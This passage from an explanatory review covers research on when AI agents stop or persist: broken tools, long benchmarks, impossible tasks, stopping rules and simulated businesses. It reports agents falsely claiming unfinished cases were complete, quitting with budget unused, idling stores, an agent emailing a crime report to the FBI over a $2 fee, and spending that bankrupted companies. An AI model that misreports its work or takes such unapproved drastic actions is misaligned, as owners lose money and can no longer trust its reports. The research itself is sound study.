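The rule worked when the program that runs the agent enforced it. After five "useless" judgments in a row, the program removed every action except answering. This raised the success rate of the four main open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points, and doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer. The positive difference in the table follows from the rule itself, so the gain in success is better evidence. The agents' judgments contributed to that gain, but perhaps not much, because the rule did only one to three points better than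 a version that received "useless" signals equally often at random steps.

#### Larger models and more reasoning

Only Claude Sonnet 5 partly based its decision to stop on the evidence without being prompted to. At the same step, it was about 12 percentage points more likely to answer if it had been failing for longer. But when left alone, it still used up its whole budget on 45% of the questions on which the enforced rule would have stopped it.

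Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length mostly stopped it from persisting with broken tools, but it then often gave up on tools that would have recovered. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered from memory on 97% of the questions with a broken tool, compared with 11% with the mode off. It also answered before getting any genuine result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. An owner who tested the model only with broken tools would think that reasoning had solved the problem.

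Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap in a simpler setting, where gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid to reach a goal behind a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The estimates are rough, since the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning.

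Neither test involves running a business, where an agent has to infer a fall in demand from noisy sales. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) compares an agent in that setting with a statistical policy that has the same information. The agent scores zero if it ignores the signs of change and one if it does as well as the policy. Separate measures record how late the agent notices a change and how often it acts on what it has noticed. An owner could use these to decide whether an agent needs better data or a rule that forces it to act.

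### What keeps an agent on course

The dead-end experiments and the broken search tool both show agents carrying on too long, but neither shows that the effort already spent is the reason. A sunk-cost effect should grow with the amount spent, but Qwen3-Next's switching fell sharply after only two dead-end searches. Xiao and Yu's two histories also contained the same number of searches, so the agents had spent equal effort and differed only in where they had spent it.

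Imitation is a better explanation. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that models treat their own earlier responses as examples to copy, and that they copy more when the record is longer, even if the situation is identical. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that a model's answers resembled its previous ones about equally closely whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. Copying would not depend on how many resources the earlier work used or who did it, which is consistent with the lack of an ownership effect. Imitation would also explain why a copy of the agent can call a result useless while the agent runs another search.

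The instructions may have contributed too. Xiao and Yu ended the dead-end record by telling the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off". An agent could take this as an order to stay on the same trail, whereas a neutral record has no clear trail. The experimenters could check this by asking the agent only to answer the question. An agent might also have mistaken the organisation at the end of the false trail for the answer, which would be an error of judgment rather than a reluctance to waste work.

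Past losses do seem to matter when language models gamble. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) counted phrases about winning back losses in slot-machine games played by six models. The phrases became more common in five of the models when the models could choose their bet sizes, and in all six when the prompt gave them a goal. In some responses, a model that had just lost made recovering its original stake its new aim, then raised its bet sharply. The counts measure what the models wrote more than what they chose, but an owner who tells an agent to "earn back the investment" may prompt the same reasoning.

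A sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do after months of work, and that matters more to an owner than the cause. The owner should test the agent partway through a long run and have a separate program apply the stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues warn that their limit of five suited tools that recovered after at most three failures, and that it can make an agent give up just before a slower tool recovers. Their rule also restarts its count after one useful result, so for a shop with noisy sales the program should instead use the running total from the sequential test.

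## When agents stop: records of benchmark runs

In the controlled experiments, agents had only a dozen or so actions, and most of their mistakes came from carrying on too long. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models, now include tasks that last hours or days, and their logs record when each agent stopped. On these longer tasks, agents often stop with most of their time unused. They also keep attempting impossible tasks, and sometimes the same model makes both errors.

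### Stopping with time to spare

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 665 runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research and engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. A program grades nearly every version an agent saves, and the best version sets the final score, so an agent cannot lower its score by continuing to work.

In 65.6% of the runs, the agent itself decided to stop, after using a median of 32% of the budget. The table shows how much the seven models differed. The last two columns rank them by how much they improved their scores after the first 5% of the budget.

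| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of budget used | Rank by gain per budget | Rank by gain per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 5 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 2 | 6 |

Handing in work, not a lack of progress, explains these stops. Zheng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in the budget, and found that the run that had improved more recently was more likely to stop. Once they allowed for the time since the last graded submission, neither recent improvement nor the current score predicted stopping. The last submission before a stop set a new best only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same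 runs. In 87% of the runs that agents ended, the agent said in its final message that the work was complete. It mentioned time in only 3%, and agents checked the clock in only 10% of all runs.

A second benchmark, FrontierSWE, gives similar results for software projects with a 20-hour limit. About 77% of its runs ended early, at a median of 53% of the limit. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but almost all the runs that ended early did so soon after a submission.

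Zheng and colleagues compared the agents that stopped with other runs by the same model on the same task that had about the same score at that moment but kept going, to see what stopping gave up. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Since the extra time was free, many of the agents that stopped had quit prematurely by the benchmark's standard. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that continued may have had a promising idea left to try. But the gain on AutoLab was about as large when the researchers also matched the runs on recent progress, which reduces this concern.

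The assessment changes if the owner pays for every hour, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the least of their budgets but made the fastest progress while they worked. This is partly because early hours tend to be the most productive for any model. But between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs were still going, the two models still ranked first and third in speed of progress.

### Reporting unfinished work as finished

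An agent may also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated cases based on real ones in which an advocate helped a patient get care. In one, the agent has to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker. The researchers ran each of 14 models three times on each case, with a limit of 150 actions.

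Agents themselves ended 744 (71%) of the 1,053 runs that left required work undone. Only 219 of the 1,053 reached the action limit. The agents had nearly always started the work, since only 3% of the runs they ended early contained no action that changed anything. A higher limit would not have helped some models, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, which ended all 87 of its incomplete runs before reaching the limit.

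The agents' final reports did not reliably show whether they had finished. Reviewers found 717 reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 32% of these claims were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were true 88% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30%. The reviewers often disagreed about how to label a report, so these figures are approximate.

Many of the agents probably did not know that they were leaving work undone, because the benchmark does not show them the list of required outcomes. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a tested route through each case, the share of runs that met every requirement rose from 30% to 92% for one and from 44% to 97% for the other. An agent winding down a shop could likewise report that the shop has closed while the lease is still running. A checklist of the steps would help the agent, and the owner could use it to check the report.

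### Giving up for lack of time

Agents in *RoboARC* more often detected that they had failed. In this benchmark, by Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), agents write code that makes simulated robots solve physical puzzles, such as separating two interlocked pieces, usually within about three hours. Of 2,214 failed runs by seven agents, 40.4% used up the budget. In an estimated 28.5%, the agent gave up and said that time was running out. Agents wrongly claimed success in under 1% of the runs they ended themselves, perhaps because checking whether two pieces are separated is easier than checking whether an insurance case is complete.

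Some of these agents had more than enough time to try again. About 15% of those that gave up because of time had more than an hour left, and a typical solved puzzle took 65 minutes from the beginning in the version of the benchmark that lets an agent start over. Agents also solved some puzzles in the last half-hour. Three of them, including GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded after minute 160 in between 11 and 15 of their 270 attempts in each version. Those agents may already have been close to a solution, though, so an agent that was stuck had a smaller chance.

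Gemini 4 Argon rarely ended a run on its own, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave up on one lock-picking puzzle with about 28 minutes left.

Agents can misjudge money as well as time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, and could check how much of each remained. Both runs ended before the agent had spent half the money, although the reviewing program it consulted had never accepted its drafts. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped exploring after five.

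A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had the opposite problem. The agent spent the 3,000 dollars in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how much work can be done in a few hours, although an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in that period. Three runs are too few to show how common either problem is.

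#### Context anxiety

A model can also underestimate how much room it has to write. Language models read and write in short pieces of text called tokens, and can handle only a limited number at once. A model shows "context anxiety" when it writes that a task will not fit within this limit when it would. The software company Cognition coined the term to describe how Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour near the limit. The term describes what a model writes and does, whether or not it has feelings.

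Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested for it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. The researchers could therefore control how long the answer had to be, and they kept every puzzle within the models' limits. A panel of language models then read the tested models' reasoning and flagged any statement that the task was too long to complete.

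The researchers counted a failure as context anxiety if the model gave up and blamed a lack of room. By this measure, context anxiety explained 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. All six models in the test date from 2025. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning showed context anxiety, after allowing for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were also 54% longer.

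Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate the length of the task. They asked each model how many tokens its solution had needed. Models that showed context anxiety overestimated by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. But they asked only after the model had answered, so the result does not show that the overestimate came before the decision to give up. A model that had just called the task too long might give a high figure to be consistent.

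Igbinedion and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. They tested it on numbers of disks it had not seen in training.

| Disks | Context anxiety before | Context anxiety after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 97% | 97% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 77% | 83% |
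| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 7% |

With seven disks, context anxiety fell by almost half, but the model still failed 93% of the puzzles, and its wrong answers were now up to 38,000 tokens long. On the hardest puzzles, then, the model had lost few correct answers by giving up, and the training mostly replaced short failures with long ones. An owner who trains or prompts an agent not to give up should also check how much it spends on tasks it cannot do.

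### Carrying on with impossible tasks

When a task has no solution, the agent should say so. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten such tasks among its 50 planning problems. In one type, the agent must deliver a package to a city, but the researchers have removed the city's only truck. The instructions included a way to declare a task unsolvable.

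The models declared the task unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks (8.9%), and in just one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. These declarations were therefore right 32 times out of 33, but a task could easily be impossible even if the model didn't say so. An owner should take such a warning seriously but not rely on getting one.

These results come from older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 and their smaller versions, which do not reason at length before they answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, identified 27% of unsolvable block-stacking problems. The GPT-4o and Gemini models did not spend much effort on the impossible tasks. When they acted step by step, about nine in ten of the tasks they failed to identify as impossible ended because they tried a forbidden move.

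In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured the cost. They began with tasks that three strong models could complete with a fixed set of software tools, then removed the tools that all three had used. For instance, a task that requires a payment becomes impossible without a payment tool. Two people checked 283 of the 1,036 altered tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were impossible.

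Each model had instructions to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 54.6% and the small Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens on average when it stopped correctly, compared with about 6,000 when it continued. Across the nine models, continuing used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

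These rates are problematic because some of the wrong continuations may be quick answers from memory rather than long struggles with missing tools. For every model, the paper lists as many impossible tasks completed correctly as tasks on which the model wrongly continued, yet it treats the same runs as failures when it counts their tokens. Cheng and colleagues looked at 100 of the supposed successes and found that in 91 the model had answered directly, without using the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers from these public benchmarks.

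Wrong continuation was less common when one model wrote a plan listing what the task required and another carried it out. In the best pair, which used Qwen3.5-122B as the planner, the rate fell to 2.6%. Changing the planner made much more difference than changing the model that carried out the plan. But a planner that refused every task would score zero on this measure, so an owner should also check how often a pair turns down work it could do.

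Longer reasoning was a less reliable remedy. It reduced wrong continuation by about 15 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models but increased it by about 5 points in the largest one. When the largest model should have stopped, it tended to suggest outside services that the user could try.

### How one model makes both errors

GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its AutoLab runs itself, typically after a fifth of the budget, yet it continued on almost a quarter of the impossible tasks. The AutoLab results suggest that the agent may stop when it has something to hand in, which could explain both findings. Such an agent will stop too early on a task where an acceptable first version comes quickly. On an impossible task it has nothing valid to hand in and so no reason to stop, and it may keep looking for something to deliver, or deliver a plan or answer that cannot be right. This is an inference from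 separate benchmarks, which used different instructions and tools. To confirm it, an experiment would need to vary both kinds of task for the same agent.

An agent can make both errors in one run, giving up on each idea too soon and staying with a failing project too long. One of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests that could not show much. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method could work, while its reviewing program kept rejecting the drafts. The instructions were partly to blame, because they required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing. A shop's agent could similarly drop each new product after one poor week and then keep the failing shop open for a year, especially if nobody has told it that it may recommend closure.

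### Abandoning a task and closing a business

A mistake in a benchmark run may not be a mistake in a business. The AutoLab agents had a fixed amount of time, and nobody benefited from the hours they left unused, so an agent that used a third of its budget wasted an opportunity. The same behaviour could be sensible in a shop, because closing a loss-making shop a month earlier saves the owner money.

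Stopping a benchmark run also destroys nothing, because the benchmark keeps the best version of the work and another agent can start the same task from the beginning. Zheng and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a new run had started whenever an agent quit. Scores would have risen if the best version counted, but if only the last version counted, they would have been about eight points lower than without restarts. A shop owner whose new start fails cannot restore the shop to the way it was in its best month.

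Stopping early in these runs also affects nobody outside the test. The patients in *BABA-Bench* are simulated, so no real person goes without a walker when an agent finishes early. Closing a real shop affects an employee, a landlord and customers. An agent that considers them might be slower to stop than it is on a benchmark, but none of these runs can show whether it would be.

A benchmark task is supposed to end, but a shop has no natural point when the work is complete. An owner therefore cannot use the share of benchmark runs that agents cut short to predict how many shops they would close. In those runs, the agents' decisions to stop had little to do with how much they could still gain, and many of their claims to have finished were false. These findings are more useful to an owner because both are reasons to ask an agent for evidence before accepting its recommendation to close.

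### Stopping on what is left to gain

A program that supervises an agent can use better evidence than the agent does to decide when to stop. Zheng and colleagues compared two kinds of evidence: how long the run has gone without improving, and its headroom, which is how far its best score is below what other runs reach on the same task.

After a long stretch without progress, a run is less likely to improve soon, but its next improvement is no smaller when it comes. Improvements are larger when a run has more headroom, meaning more points left to gain. For example, two runs of GLM-5.2 on the same task had each gone about 10% of the budget without a new best score. The run with 65 points went on to gain 22.7 more, while the run with 91 points gained only 1.0. A rule that stops every run after a fixed period without progress would have treated them alike.

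The researchers' stopping model combines the two. Let $\pi$ be the chance of an improvement in the next step, $\mu(g)$ its average size when the headroom is $g$, and $c$ the cost of one more step. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$\pi\,\mu(g)>c$$

This is the same comparison as in the breakthrough model. Suppose a step is worth taking only if its expected gain is more than half a point. If a run far below the usual level has a 10% chance of improving by 15 points at the next step, the expected gain is 1.5 points and the run should continue. Even if a long stretch without improvement cuts the chance to 5%, the expected gain is still 0.75 points. A run close to the usual level might have the same 10% chance of improving by only 2 points. Its expected gain is 0.2 points, so it should stop even if it improved a minute ago.

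Zheng and colleagues tested such rules by replaying the recorded runs. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE, mostly by using time the agents had left unused. Also restarting runs that had gone 20% of the budget without progress lowered scores by 4.6 and 11.5 points compared with restarting only after a quit. The enforced count that helped agents with a broken search tool is therefore not a good general rule. The broken tool was producing nothing useful, but restarting a stalled engineering run throws away hours of work.

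At an average of half a task's budget, a rule based on headroom beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. It helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most, by 14.2 points, because that model tends to keep working after its progress has slowed. It did little for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained 13.4 and 7.3 points from restarts. The right remedy therefore depends on which error an agent tends to make.

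For a shop, the sales of similar shops could serve as the usual level. A shop that sells far less may have more room to improve, but it may also have a worse location, which no agent can change. The benchmark doesn't have this problem because every run attempts the same task.

### Quitting when the expected value is too low

Another method estimates the agent's chance of success as it works. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that solve mathematical problems in writing and can give up at any token. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and giving up a fixed amount in between, which represents the value of the alternative, such as passing the problem to a person. The rule is to quit as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below that amount.

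Suppose giving up is worth 0.3, and the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. Halfway through, its work will look either promising, with a 90% chance of success, or poor, with a 10% chance, and the two are equally likely. A model that never quits earns 0.5 on average, and one that quits at the start earns 0.3. Under the rule, the model starts because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and quits halfway only if the work looks poor. Its average is

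$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.3=0.6$$

Davidov and colleagues proved that the rule never does worse on average than always continuing, if the model's chance of success is known exactly. It does better whenever it has some chance of making the model quit.

The rule can still make the model quit too soon. In a variant of the example, the work has only a 25% chance of looking promising, with an 85% chance of success if it does and 5% if it does not. The overall chance of success is then 25%, below the 0.3 threshold, so the model quits at once and earns 0.3. If it had worked to the halfway point and then decided, it would have earned 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.44 on average. The rule leaves out the option value of quitting later, and Davidov and colleagues accept that a rule that waits can do better for this reason.

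In practice, someone has to estimate the chance of success. The researchers trained a small network to predict it from the model's internal activity, using many solutions they could check. On a set of hard olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the rule made it give up on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best rival method. But that is only about six correct answers per 100 problems, instead of 16 if it had attempted them all. Such a strict setting makes sense only if wrong answers do serious harm or someone else can solve the problems the model gives up on.

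The same comparison applies to a shop, with the closing value in place of the fixed amount. The estimate is harder to make for a shop, because researchers can check thousands of mathematical answers in a day, but few owners have records of even a hundred similar shops.

### Training on pairs, and testing budgets

Developers can also train a model to recognise when to stop. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that gather information before making a decision, such as a medical agent that questions a patient before giving a diagnosis. The training data pairs each conversation in which the agent has learned enough and should stop with a copy changed slightly so that the agent should ask more questions. The model learns to explain the right choice in each case.

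Without the pairs, a model might learn a shortcut, such as stopping after the fifth question, which is useless when two conversations of equal length have opposite right answers. In tests on medical diagnosis and mathematics, the method improved both success and efficiency over other training methods. For a shop, a developer could write two sets of accounts with the same six months of losses, but include a large repeat order in only one. Someone would still have to decide which shop should close, and the agent would learn that person's mistakes too.

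Zheng and colleagues cite *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of budget awareness, for the finding that agents keep spending on doomed tasks. They also cite *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which found that agents misjudge how long their own work takes. The research agents with 3,000 dollars could look up what they had left and still misjudged it, so showing an agent its budget is not enough. It is safer for the owner to set a spending limit for each stage, so that an agent cannot use up the whole budget on exploration.

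### Permission to quit

The simplest remedy is to tell an agent that it may quit. In October 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* with 12 models on simulated tasks in which a careless action could cause harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Some agents received only the task, while others were also explicitly told to quit if they could not be sure that continuing was safe.

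The explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for the commercial models. The average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. One language model simulated the tools and another judged the results, so the scores depend partly on how well those models recognise harm. Even so, the small loss of helpfulness suggests that the agents mostly quit tasks where they would have done little good.

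In these tasks, quitting was usually the cautious choice, because an agent that stopped left things as they were. An agent that runs a shop can't do this. If it stops working, orders go unanswered and the rent still falls due. If it closes the shop, the owner may be unable to reverse the steps it takes. An owner who wants to give a similar instruction should therefore define quitting, for example as taking no new orders, delivering the existing ones and asking the owner what to do next.

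## Businesses run by AI, simulated and real

Unlike a benchmark task, a business goes on until somebody closes it or the money runs out. To study how agents handle this, researchers have built simulated businesses that trade for a year or more, and a few companies have put agents in charge of real shops. Most of the simulations don't give the agent an option to close the business, though one early agent announced that it was closing anyway.

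### The vending machine that could not close

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested nine models as managers of a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses. Each agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods from wholesalers by email and told a second agent when to stock the machine. A run ended early only if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

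Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the nine, with an average of $2,218 at the end of its five runs. But in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it never managed to stock the machine. Its mistakes built on one another:

1. The agent received an email with an expected delivery date. When that date came, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. The goods could arrive later in the day, so the second agent found nothing and reported errors. The agent only had to wait for the delivery notice.
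2. It treated the errors as a breakdown of the whole system. It searched for a support team that did not exist and sent urgent emails to imaginary executives.
3. It assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales. The real condition was ten days without paying the fee, and the agent had enough money to pay for more than 230 days.
4. It emailed a notice of closure and then acted as if the business had closed. None of its tools could close the business, so the notice changed nothing.
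5. When the fee continued, it concluded that somebody was stealing from a closed business. It addressed a report of "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476.

The simulation program kept prompting the agent to continue. The agent replied that the business was dead and was now a matter for the police, and it never resumed trading.

The first mistake was small, and the agent could have recovered from it at any time before the run ended. The fourth mistake matters most for a real wind-down, because the agent confused announcing a closure with carrying it out.

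In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed and that it could not continue. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on a delivery email that its goods had arrived, had the machine stocked and made some sales. If it had used a working "close" button at message 245, nobody would have found out that the business could recover.

These models are now old. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The research group Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that year, and says even the top models earn only a small fraction of this. An ordinary person might earn much less than $63,000. In the original version, the one person who tried the task finished with $844, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average.

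### Agents that gradually stop working

An agent can also give up on a business without announcing it. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on running an online store for a simulated year. The store held no stock and bought each item from a supplier only after a customer had ordered it. Each agent began with 3,000 yuan, including a 1,000-yuan security deposit, and could act twice a day. Every model ran three times in a simple control program and three in one with added memory and planning tools.

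To measure how steadily an agent worked, the researchers found its least active 30 days and calculated the share of its turns in which it did anything. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Who ran the store | Final assets (yuan) | Turns used in the least active 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People with no experience of online selling | 217,610 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, with memory tools | 59,460 | 22% |
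| GPT-5.6 Sol, simple program | 40,890 | 99% |
| A fixed set of rules | 24,480 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6, with memory tools | 23,960 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, simple program | 6,560 | 31% |

Across the 16 combinations of model and program, those that used their tools more tended to finish with more money, but steady work did not guarantee a good result. The fixed rules never missed a turn, yet earned less than half as much as Qwen3.7-Max, which was idle for long periods. Qwen's three runs differed widely, however.

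Some agents slowed down because of a specific false belief. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Claude Opus 4.8 decided in one run that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, but each product had its own demand, and the store shrank from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the year as ending on day 285 and stopped replacing products with 83 days left. It corrected the mistake only after day 285 had passed.

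An agent that does this has in effect closed the business without recommending closure. Requiring sign-off does not help, because the agent never proposes anything for a person to approve. The owner would need a separate program that reports how long the agent has been idle. An idle store cost little in this simulation because it held no stock, but the owner of a physical shop would keep paying rent while making no sales.

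### Bankruptcy with money in another account

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made cash much harder to manage. Each agent had 100,000 yuan and could run up to four online stores at once for a simulated year. It had to pay for stock in advance. The platform held the money from each sale for nine days and then put it in a wallet, where it stayed until the agent moved it to the bank. An agent went bankrupt if its bank balance was negative for ten days in a row.

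Eighteen models ran the year five times each, and ten of the 90 episodes ended in bankruptcy. Qwen3.5-Plus went bankrupt four times, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro twice each. Agents got a reminder of the ten-day rule when their cash ran low, but no tool showed how many days they had already been overdrawn. Agents were overdrawn on 177 mornings in total, and on 66 of them they could have covered the overdraft by withdrawing money already in the wallet.

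Reporting the number of overdrawn days might not have been enough. In the experiment with a broken search tool, small models kept searching even when they could see a running count of useless results. It would be safer for a program outside the agent to count the days and make the withdrawal.

Low cash was also a poor sign that a business should close. In 49 of the 90 episodes, cash was lowest in January, when the agents had paid for stock but received little from sales. The two models that earned the most, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, kept the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. A rule that closed any business with little cash after its first month could have ended some of the best ones. A better rule would also count the money the platform still owed the business.

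Agents in this simulation could close a store to end its daily charge of 60 to 130 yuan, then keep the unsold stock in a warehouse or sell it for 10% of its cost. They could later open the same kind of store again for 500 yuan, but with the lowest possible reputation. GPT-5.6 Sol opened nine stores a year on average and could run only four at once, so it must have closed at least five. Closing stores may not explain its success, since the number of stores that agents opened did not predict their profit.

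Closing would often have come too late to save much for the agents that failed. In one episode, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with stock in January, could not sell enough of it and went bankrupt in May. If an agent spends 80,000 of its 100,000 yuan on stock that would resell for only 8,000, its closing value immediately falls to 28,000. The owner of such a business gains more from being able to approve or refuse large purchases than from being able to approve or refuse the closure that follows.

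### Companies that lose money without going bankrupt

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days. Each company began with $500,000 in cash, plus stock with a liquidation value of $16,000. Its agent made decisions once a week. The score was the final cash plus the liquidation value of the remaining stock, minus the starting $516,000. Each model ran 24 companies, and so did a fixed set of rules.

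| Who ran the company | Average gain or loss | Bankruptcies out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,940 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,440 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,040 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −$47,300 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 |

Of the 216 companies, 145 lost money but only 16 went bankrupt. An owner who closed companies only when they went bankrupt would have kept open at least 129 that were worth less at the end than at the start.

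Some companies went bankrupt too quickly for a monthly review to prevent it. On day 105 of one run, Doubao raised its stock targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The next day the company spent about $469,000 on stock, leaving it with $57. It went bankrupt on day 110, two days before the agent's next decision, while it still held stock that would have sold for about $152,000. In another run, DeepSeek V4 Pro set development and marketing budgets totaling more than $138,000 a day, and its company went bankrupt three days later. A spending limit would have prevented both bankruptcies, but a stopping rule based on past results would not have.

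The two best models were willing to close parts of a business. Both cut capacity they did not need to meet sales, although they could not recover what they had spent building it. GPT-6 Astra also wound down one run in an orderly way. On day 490 it stopped reordering, and over the last ten days it sold most of its stock. Cash rose from about $549,000 to $583,000, and only 53 units remained. Because it knew the closing date in advance, the run does not show whether it could choose when to begin a wind-down.

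### What closing on the first day would have saved

Any agent should at least do better than one that closes on the first day and keeps its starting money, but many of these models did worse.

| Simulation | Could the agent close? | Starting value | Models that finished lower on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | No | $500 | 4 of 9 |
| MerchantBench | It could take every product off sale | 3,000 yuan | 0 of 8 |
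| E-Commerce Bench | Yes, one store at a time | 100,000 yuan | 3 of 18 |
| CEO Arena | No | $516,000 | 5 of 8 |

The table leaves out any cost of closing and relies on hindsight, since no agent knew on the first day how its business would do. It also doesn't show whether closing halfway would have been better, which depends on what the agent had left by then and how it would have traded afterwards. Still, the results differ so much that the same persistent agent could look sensible in one simulation and reckless in the other. Giving up was a mistake for the average agent in MerchantBench, where every model made money. In CEO Arena, most owners would have been better off if their agent had closed the company immediately.

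Doing nothing is very different from closing. Yan and colleagues also tested a passive company, which kept its opening prices, restocked automatically and changed nothing else. They substituted it for each model in turn, under one set of market conditions. Six of the eight models did better than it, while Claude Sonnet 5 did about $132,000 worse and Doubao about $338,000 worse.

The published differences imply that the passive company lost about $169,000 on average. Its overheads were at least $400 a day, or $200,000 over the period, and its sales covered only a small part of that. Gemini 3.8 Flash did about $49,000 better but still lost about $120,000. An owner who compares an agent only with an idle business may therefore keep funding a business that should close.

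A simulation's scoring can also remove any reason to close a company in time. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models manage a simulated company's finances for 132 months. Each month the agent could update the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing, but it could not close the company. The agent scored zero if the company ran out of cash, which happened in 84% of the runs.

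Under that scoring, an agent with a failing company loses nothing by gambling its remaining money on a recovery. A real owner would want that money back. If developers train agents on simulations like this one, they should add a way to close the business and give credit for the value left at closing. Otherwise the agents may learn to keep operating until nothing is left.

Researchers could test the decision to close by giving agents a way to shut down and including some businesses that cannot succeed. After an agent closed a business, the simulation could continue under a standard policy to show what the agent had given up. E-Commerce Bench would suit this well because its customers and suppliers always respond the same way to the same actions.

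### Real shops

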